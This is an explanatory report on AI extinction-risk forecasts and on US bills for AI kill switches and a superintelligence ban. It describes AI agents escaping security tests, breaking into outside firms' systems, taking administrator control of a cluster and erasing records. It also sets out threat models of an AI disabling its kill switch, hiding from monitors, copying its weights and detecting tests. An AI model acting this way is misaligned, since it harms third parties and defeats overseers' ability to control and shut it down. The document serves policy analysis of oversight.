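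Surveys reach people who are less famous and mostly have less at stake. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specified loss of control. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the same medians from AI Impacts' late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of those who answered gave a chance of at least 10%.

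In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts debated these risks with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. The two groups' estimates still differed widely after months of discussion.

| Whose estimate | Figure | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% | All humans killed | Ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Extinction | Thirty years |
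| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | Extinction | Not stated |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated |
| AI researchers, 2022 and 2023 (median) | 5% | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Not stated |
| AI researchers, 2022 and 2023 (median) | 10% | The same, through loss of control | Not stated |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament (median) | 3% | Extinction | By 2100 |
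| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament (median) | 0.38% | Extinction | By 2100 |

Nolan rightly calls the survey's 10% close to Hubinger's figure, but the researchers were asked about any time in the future and Hubinger about the next ten years, so he is considerably more alarmed than they were. He also appears more alarmed than Hinton. Spread evenly over thirty years, Hinton's 10–20% is between 0.35% and 0.74% a year, compared with at least 1% for Hubinger. Coxon's deadline, "the end of the decade", is 2030, whereas Hubinger's ten years run to 2036. Several headlines combined Coxon's date with Hubinger's authority.

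The two survey medians also contradict each other. Extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet the question about loss of control had the higher median. Different people answered the two versions in 2023, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. But mentioning loss of control seems to have doubled the typical figure, and an estimate that depends this much on wording can't be precise.

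Benthall raises a related complaint about Marks's phrase, asking what could be "similarly bad" to human extinction. One possibility in the surveys is that people survive but permanently lose power over their own future. That may well be as bad, but it is a different event, and someone who fears it strongly could still doubt that AI will kill everyone. Benthall would prefer to calculate risk as engineers do, multiplying the chance of a hazard by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. That calculation can't begin until someone defines the hazard, which remains vague for AI.

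No forecast of extinction has a track record, because extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to check the forecasts. Researchers can check predictions about AI's progress, and experts have mostly underestimated its speed. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave AI about a 9% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it about 2%. It reached that standard in July 2025. Researchers in the first of the two AI Impacts surveys gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060, and those in the second moved the date to 2047.

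These misses are a reason to distrust anyone who gives a low probability to the first step, the arrival of superintelligence, but they don't help estimate the probability of the later steps. A forecaster who correctly predicts how quickly AI learns mathematics can still be wrong about whether it will escape control, and nothing that has happened so far tests the claim that an escaped system would kill everyone.

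### Fear as marketing

Hubinger's post appeared a few weeks before Anthropic expected to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Axios reports that many people took it as either a terrible blunder or "a calculated dose of fear marketing". In the marketing interpretation, a product that could end the world must be extraordinarily powerful, and so worth investing in. Critics also say that frightened governments may write rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow.

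Coxon replied that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His shares in OpenAI weaken this reply slightly, since talk of immensely powerful AI might raise the value of every AI company. But a person trying to get rich would have stayed at Anthropic for another two months. His argument doesn't apply to Hubinger, Marks or Amodei, who still work at Anthropic.

It is strange advertising for insiders to say that Anthropic has no plan for controlling its future product, particularly when the company must disclose its risks to investors in a legal document. Anthropic's official response to the resignation was much more conventional and praised the company's safeguards. Axios adds in *Behind the Curtain* that insiders work with models weeks before the public sees them, and with early training data on later models months ahead, so they may be reacting to progress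 that outsiders cannot see.

Neither side can prove a motive from what people say, so it makes sense to look at what they do. The New York legislator Alex Bores pointed out that OpenAI has worked to weaken proposals for mandatory audits in several states. This counts against the sincerity of the company more than that of its researchers, who don't direct its lobbying.

Another financial suspicion is that AI companies want a slowdown because they can no longer afford the race. They are spending hundreds of billions of dollars, and a company that cut back alone would look weak to investors. If all of them had to slow down for safety, each could save money without falling behind. Nolan reports that OpenAI's share sale had slipped towards 2027, which fits this theory, but most of the other evidence does not. Anthropic's expected valuation had roughly doubled since June, and on the day Coxon resigned,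 OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. The theory also doesn't explain why the most insistent calls come from safety researchers, who were making them when money was plentiful.

### Distraction from present harms

Marcus accepts that AI poses many real risks, but argues that "constant focus on absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made matters worse, because politicians who focus on them neglect the harm AI is already doing. Benthall likewise thinks more mundane losses are far more likely. Marcus did see some value in Coxon's posts, because they showed how people at OpenAI and Anthropic think. He considers some of what Coxon wrote true and some speculative, and complains that the media seldom separate what a researcher has witnessed from what lies outside his expertise.

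Public concern about data centres rose as warnings of extinction grew louder, so talk of extinction does not seem to have crowded out this worry. Lichtenberg cites a recent Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 64% of respondents opposed building data centres rapidly and 77% worried about electricity prices. He thinks this existing anger helped Coxon's message spread.

Senators of both parties responded to Coxon within two days. Marcus may still be right about Congress, because legislative time is scarcer than public attention. Much depends on which measures lawmakers choose. An audit of a company's safety practices could address both present and future harms, but a ban on superintelligence would not help someone a chatbot has already hurt.

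### No proof and no remedy

Several journalists were frustrated that Coxon had frightened people without giving them anything to act on. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026), Forlini objected that he didn't name a dangerous project that somebody could shut down, produce emails or screenshots, or suggest a law. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and predicted the result would be "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News thought Coxon wasn't a whistleblower, because he had revealed nothing private about either company.

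Coxon acknowledged that he revealed no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe, Gizmodo reports. Critics who expected a scandal can fairly complain that he gave no evidence of misconduct, but he objected to the race itself, which both companies conduct openly. For specific evidence that developers are losing control of their systems, critics could turn to the accounts of the Hugging Face break-in, which are far more detailed than anything one employee could have leaked.

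Coxon raised the possibility of a temporary ban but did not say who would impose it, how anyone would check compliance or what would end it. Forlini allows that his vagueness may have helped by making it easier for other researchers to speak up without having to prove a case.

### Inside the companies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." His essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published the day before, began with two of Coxon's worries, recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face attack. But Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed that Anthropic set its own pace and let outside evaluators watch.

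Paddo concludes that the two men agree about the danger but disagree about who should be in charge. Coxon thinks no private company should decide when to enter the most dangerous stage, and under Amodei's proposal Anthropic would still decide. Paddo goes too far in saying that Amodei's agreement "changed nothing", since evaluators with real access can discover things a company would prefer to keep quiet, as METR did that autumn. But the evaluators could not have ordered Anthropic to stop.

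Some of the doubts concerned existing models. Pachocki considers Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's ability to check its models by reading their reasoning was already declining. The company also had an unreleased model stronger than Astra. On the day Coxon resigned, it revealed that this model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, Axios reports.

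A company could keep its strongest models for internal use, which would protect the public from misuse but do much less to prevent loss of control. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. Pachocki's proposed safety bars would also apply to such models, because developers would have to meet them to continue development, whether or not they planned to release the model.

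## The kill switch bills

US law does not require AI companies to be able to shut down their models, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). Two bills in Congress would require this. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House on 23 July, would also let the federal government order a shutdown. Sen. John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave that decision to the company. Under either bill, a company that had to switch off one model could still train another, so neither is a plan for slowing AI development.

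### What the House bill covers

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) applies to AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. If an advanced chip rents for $2.50 an hour, that is 40 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for about five and a half months. If rental prices halved, a developer could use twice as much computing power before the act applied.

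A company must comply if it runs such a system or a product built on one, offers it to others as an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. These conditions could cover a large software company that builds on someone else's model, although the sponsors speak of "developers". A company that trained an enormous model but had no customers would not have to comply.

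It is less clear how the bill treats internal models at companies that also sell AI. OpenAI is one such company, but its customers weren't paying for the research model behind most of the July break-in. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes the bill as covering companies that earn $500 million from a model above the computing threshold. Read strictly, that could mean a company needs a switch only for the models it sells, but a looser reading would require one for all its large models once any of them qualifies the company.

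The bill gives most of the practical work to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect government networks and critical infrastructure. CISA could settle which companies and systems the bill covers. It would have 90 days to update the definitions and would then revise them every year.

CISA would also have 90 days to write rules requiring each company to maintain the ability to do four things:

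- stop inference, which means running a finished model to produce output
- cut off all of the system's users
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
- shut the system down completely

The sponsors' summary, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026), adds the ability to throttle, or slow down, a system. The bill only requires CISA to consider mandating throttling and other milder measures, such as disabling a single capability or moving users to an earlier version. CISA would publish standards for carrying out a shutdown, but companies could ignore them, and the bill does not expressly require anyone to test a switch. *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a 5 Calls campaign page for voters with text by the advocacy group ControlAI, incorrectly says that the bill makes companies submit systems for testing before release.

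### Orders, reports and penalties

The secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA's director, could order a company to act after finding that a "covered incident" has occurred. The secretary would first have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. An AI system causes a covered incident if it does any of the following outside structured testing:

- sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
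- does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by removing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorised access to its own weights

Only the provision on deaths and damage requires any harm, so the power covers much more than the "catastrophic harm" in the sponsors' summary. A coding agent that hid a shortcut from the program monitoring it could qualify.

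The power is also narrower than its supporters suggest. The secretary can issue an order only after an incident has happened, although Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praises the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk" of catastrophe. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lieu's office attributes this to the models' hacking abilities, calls the use of an export law awkward, and presents the bill as the remedy. But the new power would not have applied, because a model that is merely able to hack has not caused a covered incident.

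An order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where feasible, and confirm that it has complied. CISA then verifies compliance by audit or inspection, and the secretary reports to Congress.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Company reports a covered incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| Secretary decides whether to issue an order | None |
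| Company carries out the order | "As soon as practicable" |
| Company asks the secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| Secretary replies | 5 days, after which silence counts as refusal |
| Company asks a federal appeals court to review the order | 60 days after the order |

A company that broke the rules could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for defying an order. Each day of defiance could cost a company that earns $500 million a year about 15 days' revenue, but a company that earns $50 billion a year only about 15% of one day's revenue. The larger company might choose to pay the penalty and keep operating. A lawsuit, which the bill also allows, would work better against a company of that size because a judge can order it to comply.

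### Kennedy's bill in the Senate

Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told the Senate that any advanced model sold in the United States has "got to have a kill switch". The company would be responsible for using it. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Kennedy said before going to the floor that this seemed the only idea that could pass soon. Kennedy thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the November elections and probably in the session after them.

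On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it by objecting. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul warned that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into programs that analyse prescriptions. He offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused, arguing that another study could further delay action.

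The next day Paul told reporters it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor, and called for testimony from people who work in it. WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) points out that senators had met technology executives to outline an AI plan three years earlier and had passed no safeguards since.

Paul's question about doctors is fair to ask about any bill on "advanced" AI. The House bill partly addresses it, because its revenue threshold would exempt every clinic and nearly every maker of medical software. His objection to skipping the hearings is harder to answer, because the difficult part of a kill switch law is its definitions, and senators would have had no chance to amend them.

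### An agent that escapes a test

If an agent in a company's security test escapes its isolated environment and gets into another firm's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July, the victim may well notice first. It can secure its network and call the police, but it may not know whose agent it is dealing with, and the government can't order a shutdown until someone finds out. Hugging Face did not know whose agent was responsible when it disclosed its intrusion. The House bill might help a little. It covers few companies and lets CISA demand documents and testimony, so CISA could ask each company to check its records.

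The developer might notice an incident late or not at all. The House bill does not require companies to monitor their tests, and Kennedy did not mention such a requirement when he presented his bill. In Anthropic's own security tests, Claude models got into three outside companies' systems after a contractor gave them internet access by mistake. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's disclosure, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). The earliest incident could date from April. Under the House bill, the 15-day reporting period would have started with the review.

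Even a prompt report might not lead to an order, because the bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its faults, and the bill specifies that it takes place in a controlled environment. The government could argue that the exemption ends once an agent escapes that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company could reply that the test was still running and the agent was still trying to pass it, as was the case in July.

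The sponsors say the bill addresses the Hugging Face break-in, but their published text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part. They probably wrote the exemption so that companies could provoke bad behaviour in the laboratory without reporting it. That aim is sensible, and the bill could preserve it with an added sentence that ends the exemption when a system reaches anyone else's computers.

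If the exemption did not apply, the agent's pursuit of an unintended goal would be enough for an order. In the July case, the agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and OpenAI staff discovered the connection on 20 July. OpenAI's report to the government would have been due on 4 August, 24 days after the agents got in and three weeks after Hugging Face had locked them out. Moran has separately introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require a report to the Commerce Department within seven days. That would have moved the deadline to 27 July, about two weeks after Hugging Face had locked the agents out.

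Under Kennedy's bill, the company would act alone. This could be faster, since engineers can stop a test without waiting for three government departments to confer, but it depends entirely on the company's judgement. OpenAI could already stop its agents in July, so a legal duty to have a kill switch would have changed nothing. In late June, its staff had investigated a security alert from the same kind of test and advised against stopping it. The House bill would at least provide a second decision-maker if a company knew about an attack and hesitated.

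Stopping the agents would not stop everything they had started. Any program they had installed on the victim's machines would keep running, and stolen passwords would work until someone changed them. The company's other models would stay on unless the order included them, and one of them could continue the agents' work, as an OpenAI model did on 19 July with material that earlier agents had left behind. The House bill would require the company to preserve its records, but only after it received an order. OpenAI's engineers erased the agents' first message board before the attack on Hugging Face began.

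### What a switch cannot reach

A large model is a file of numbers that does nothing until someone loads it onto a group of specialised chips. A developer that owns or rents all of those chips can stop the model by ending the programs that run it, disconnecting them from the network or turning off the power. This stops every conversation and agent that depends on the model, wherever the users are.

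A developer's kill switch doesn't affect a copy of the model on chips that someone else controls, whether a thief or the model itself moved it there. Copying a frontier model is much harder than copying a computer virus, because the file is huge and needs expensive hardware to run at a useful speed. This gives defenders some time, and it makes sense for the House bill to treat a system's unauthorised access to its own weights as an incident even if no copy gets out.

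Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. They can turn off their own online services, but they can't recall the copies on other people's machines. A kill switch is therefore best suited to models whose developers keep the weights private. Lieu pointed to such "advanced closed-weight models" when he argued for the bill on 6 August (*‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). The House bill requires CISA to consider how companies release their weights when it updates the definitions, but changing the definitions would not give developers control over downloaded copies.

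A capable system might also attack the switch. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, describes a hypothetical rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. OpenAI's agents gained some of the access this would require in July, when they took administrator control of one of the company's research clusters. They could have tampered with a kill switch that ran as an ordinary program on that cluster. Engineers can put the controls on separate equipment for which the AI has no credentials, and keep a manual way to cut the power. The House bill leaves such choices to CISA's rules and voluntary standards.

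All of these methods work only if somebody notices the danger in time. If a system behaved well until it had copied itself, nobody would have a reason to use the switch while it still worked. The bills therefore protect better against clumsy incidents like the one in July than against the patient, deceptive superintelligence feared by those who warn of extinction, against which they offer the least protection.

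### The cost of a mistaken shutdown

Companies and public services increasingly run on a few AI models, and switching one off could interrupt all of them at once. A shutdown order could even disable a model that other firms were using to defend themselves against the attack that prompted it. If a week's shutdown would cost users $1 billion and an unchecked incident would do $20 billion of damage, a shutdown that was certain to work would be worth ordering whenever the chance of that damage was above 5%. If the shutdown had only an even chance of working, perhaps because copies were running elsewhere, the threshold would rise to 10%. Disabling one dangerous function might cost only $100 million, which would lower the threshold to 0.5% if it were certain to work.

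These figures are invented, but they show why milder measures matter. An official who can only turn a model off has to wait for much stronger evidence than one who can restrict it. The House bill directs CISA to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure, but CISA does not have to require a backup.

The same arithmetic sets no useful limit when the feared damage is human extinction, because almost any probability would then justify almost any shutdown. The bill sets a limit by requiring that an incident has already happened.

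A company that receives a mistaken order has to obey it while it appeals. If the company uses all of its 48 hours and the secretary never replies, it waits a week before the appeal counts as refused. It can go sooner to the appeals court, which could suspend the order. But the bill sets no expiry date for orders and provides no compensation for the company or its customers.

The Washington Examiner article goes further and argues that a kill switch would itself cause a disaster. There is a real danger that hackers could take over the mechanism and turn off a model that hospitals or banks depend on. But companies that host their own models can already cut off their customers, so a law would add only a little to the danger, as long as CISA's rules made the existing controls more secure.

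### The risk of political abuse

The secretary of homeland security and the two officials the secretary must consult are all political appointees. No judge reviews the evidence before an order takes effect. The definition of an incident includes concealment and unintended goals even if they cause no harm, so a secretary who wanted to punish a company could probably find a qualifying incident in its records. The public might never see the evidence, because the bill exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom of information laws and sets no deadline for the secretary's report to Congress.

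The provision on individual users is also open to abuse. Companies must be able to suspend any account that the secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or merely the company's terms of service, and the secretary could require such a suspension in an emergency order. The order must follow a qualifying incident and be proportionate to it, but a government might still use a real incident as an excuse to cut off a newspaper or an opposition campaign.

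Kennedy's design avoids these dangers by giving the government no switch to abuse. But the public then has to trust a company to turn off its own product when every hour offline costs it money. Congress could compromise by letting the secretary act at once but requiring a judge to confirm the order within a few days. Deleting the reference to terms of service would also help.

Supporters can point out that the government is already willing to block models. It imposed export controls on Anthropic's models under a law written for a different purpose. The House bill would at least require a stated finding, consultation, a proportionate response and a report to Congress. This is a good argument for a specific law, but a weaker one for this bill, which would leave the older powers in place.

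### The supporters' answer

The bill's backers do not claim it would solve the whole problem. Connor Leahy, who runs ControlAI's US operation, called it "a great step in the right direction" and said more work was needed on the risk of extinction from superintelligence. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compared the switch to a car's brakes, which make it safe to drive fast. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had told the BBC in June that the industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal. The sponsors also cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. The poll shows broad support for the general idea but is little evidence that voters support this bill's definitions or would accept the consequences of a shutdown.

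For now, there is a fairly strong argument that a limited power is better than none. The most capable closed models run on large groups of chips that their developers can turn off, and the July attack dwindled when many of the agents' runs stopped. A law could make every large company maintain that ability, including companies that take safety less seriously than OpenAI or Anthropic. It would do more good if it also required companies to monitor their tests and report escapes within hours. The main risk is that Congress might pass a kill switch law and assume it has dealt with the danger of losing control.

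In August Lieu wanted the House to pass the bill by the end of the year. The bill is now H.R. 9917, and ControlAI has been asking voters to press their representatives to cosponsor it. Kennedy's bill remained blocked after Paul's objection, and Kennedy told Fox News there was "no appetite" among Senate Republicans for regulating AI. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the day before Kennedy's request that none of the senators with AI bills could say when a vote might come. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) had already cited sources who said the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027 was a different one, which Sens. Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still writing.

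## The bill to ban superintelligence and pause frontier models

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate), by Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced models. People can support either measure without the other. Under the kill switch bills, a company that switched off one model could start training another the same day, which this bill would prevent. Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September and unveiled the text on 23 September.

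### The ban, the pause and the new department

According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines a system as superintelligent if it outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, or if it can devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had given a wider definition that covered systems that "match" people across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The summary gave undermining the US government as an example of disempowerment.

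The ban also covers systems that fall short of superintelligence but have a "precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" it. The bill lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the capacity to get around restrictions and hack into computers, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, even if it were kept inside the company.

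The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would then need a charter from the department, and would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public. The department would also monitor frontier models throughout their life, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence, and work with the State Department on international agreements. A board of experts would advise the department.

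Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", in which the government dissolves the company. Sanders and Casar compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The sponsors present the pause as holding companies to their own promises. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quotes OpenAI's commitment to "halt further development" if its technology advanced faster than its safeguards, along with similar commitments by Meta and Anthropic. It says none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honour these commitments. That is a little unfair to OpenAI, which suspended some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI itself decided when to stop and restart, and the sponsors object to leaving that decision to companies.

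Because the pause has no end date, its length would depend heavily on the president. Large government departments are rarely "fully staffed", and a president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. A president who disliked the pause could appoint a secretary to write weak rules quickly. President Trump would be more likely to appoint such a secretary, since he told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

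### Which systems the definition covers

Whether a model beats human performance depends on which humans it is compared with. Suppose an examiner lists 100 kinds of mental work, and a model does better than the average adult at 80 of them, a trained professional at 55 and the world's best specialist at 20. The model beats the average adult and the professional at most of the tasks, so it is an illegal superintelligence by either standard, but it is far from one by the standard of the best specialist. The examiner could also change the result by choosing different tasks, since models do much better on written tests than on work that takes months.

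Current models probably already outperform the average adult on most written tests, and in September OpenAI had an unreleased model that had solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. A court could reasonably decide that the first half of the definition covers some existing models.

Other texts define superintelligence more narrowly. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a statement that described it as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an earlier bill by Sens. Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut), lists several characteristics and covers only systems that have all of them or could easily be modified to have them. Either approach would leave more of today's models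 legal, but would also let developers get closer to the point that worries the ban's sponsors.

The second half of the Sanders–Casar definition, about destroying or disempowering humanity, is closer to the actual fear. It covers systems that follow their operators' instructions as well as those that don't, which makes sense if a small group might use AI to seize power. But nobody can test for this ability directly. Examiners would have to infer it from simulated tests of hacking, planning and persuasion, and experts would disagree about how much the results prove.

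The precursor traits are the most problematic. A chatbot that can bluff at poker can deceive a human, and a coding agent that can edit its own standing instructions arguably modifies its own functions. In their September press release, the sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, concludes that by the sponsors' own account the bill would outlaw the models frontier companies already have. That is correct on a literal reading, but it is hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI and his hope for "medical breakthroughs".

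The sponsors could answer that the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so companies could repair their models instead of destroying them. Removal may work for knowledge about viruses, but it is much less likely to work for AI research, because the skills involved are mostly ordinary programming and reasoning, and a model without them would be of little use.

Congress could replace "greatly accelerate" with a number, but someone would then have to measure the acceleration. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so if the legal limit were 2 times, the company might not know whether it was committing a crime.

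### Capabilities and computing power

Even with a precise definition, developers couldn't reliably tell before training whether a model would be illegal. They can predict fairly well how much a model's average error will fall as they train it with more computing power, but not which abilities it will gain. They find those by testing the trained model, which they already possess by then. A company might therefore break the law before careful testing revealed it, and could truthfully say it hadn't known if it had been careless about testing.

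Reason complains that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, and it seems the right standard for a danger that nobody can confirm in advance. A law that punished only people who intended to create a forbidden system would miss a developer who knowingly took the risk. The complaint is stronger given the loose list of traits, since researchers can't judge the risk of creating a forbidden system if they can't tell what is forbidden. Congress could reduce the problem by protecting a company that finds a forbidden capability, stops work and reports it at once.

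Computing power is easier to regulate because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. An Nvidia H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. Reaching 10^25 operations takes 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 7 million chip-hours. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that costs about $17 million. The table applies the same calculation to the limits in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the House kill switch bill and a draft international agreement by the nonprofit MIRI. The kill switch bill sets its limit in dollars, which the table converts to operations.

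| Proposal | Operations | Rental cost | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10^24 | $1.7 million | 3 days |
| Sanders–Casar pause | 10^25 | $17 million | 29 days |
| House kill switch bill | About 6 × 10^25 | $100 million | 5½ months |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10^26 | $170 million | 9½ months |

The Sanders–Casar pause has a low limit by current standards, although press reports describe it as applying to the most advanced AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The pause would stop companies from training a successor with half as many operations.

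A fixed limit on operations also becomes less restrictive as methods improve. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could stay just under 10^25 operations and reach a level of performance that would have taken 27 times as many at the start. If AI doubled the speed at which researchers find better methods, the same gain would take a year and a half.

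This is a serious weakness when the fear is AI that improves itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that progress from better methods could be especially fast because it doesn't have to wait for more chips. A company could obey the limit on training while thousands of automated researchers looked for ways to get better results from less computing power.

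Regulators could lower the limit each year to keep pace, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would allow officials to revise its limit by rule. But cutting the Sanders–Casar limit threefold every year would bring it to about 4 × 10^23 operations after three years. That much computing costs less than $1 million, so the law would start to cover universities and small companies. Some developers could also avoid the limit by training a small model on a large model's answers, which passes on many of the large model's abilities with much less computing.

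A computing limit lets developers know in advance what is legal, but computing power is only a rough measure of danger. A ban on capabilities addresses the danger more directly but gives developers little warning, so the bill sensibly includes both. Its computing limit would work best as a trigger for inspection, with examiners testing a model at several points during training. Even then, examiners might miss some dangers, because models are increasingly able to detect tests.

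### The case for a ban

Supporters of a ban argue that people may get only one chance to build superintelligence safely. Engineers make aircraft safe partly by studying crashes, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody could learn from a failed superintelligence in this way, because it would prevent people from correcting it. They think present training methods produce systems whose aims nobody chose, so the outcome would be the same whichever company or country built it first, however careful the developer was.

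This explains why supporters of the ban reject ordinary regulation. Licences, audits and kill switches depend on officials being able to find a fault and have it repaired. The encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban* reports that supporters think even limited experiments with systems smarter than people could have irreversible results. If they are right, the law has to stop development some way short of the dangerous point, and will inevitably forbid some systems that would have been harmless.

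Cappelletti reports that two employees of frontier companies made similar arguments when they endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that people "shouldn’t be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, expects "an existential catastrophe for humanity" on the present course. Both spoke for themselves, and a few endorsements don't show how common their view is among colleagues.

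Sanders also argues that the future of humanity should not be "left in the hands of a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Even someone who put the probability of extinction at 1% could object to a private company taking that chance on everyone's behalf. Casar says that no other industry sets its own limits according to how much risk it is willing to accept.

The October 2025 statement made both arguments. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports building it. Its signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the businessman Richard Branson. The Sanders–Casar ban has no built-in way of ending, although this difference is smaller than it sounds because Congress can repeal any law. Still, researchers have more reason to study how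 to make superintelligence safe if their work could help end the ban.

Britain has a similar campaign. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a speech comparing superintelligence to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one’s command", and reports that ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

### MIRI's draft international agreement

The most detailed proposal for a worldwide ban is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that accept the same limits. The draft mostly avoids having to define superintelligence because it restricts what developers need to build it.

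The proposal would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations. Developers could do runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under monitoring, and smaller ones freely. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could train a new one with even a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. Governments would also have to find and monitor every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s.

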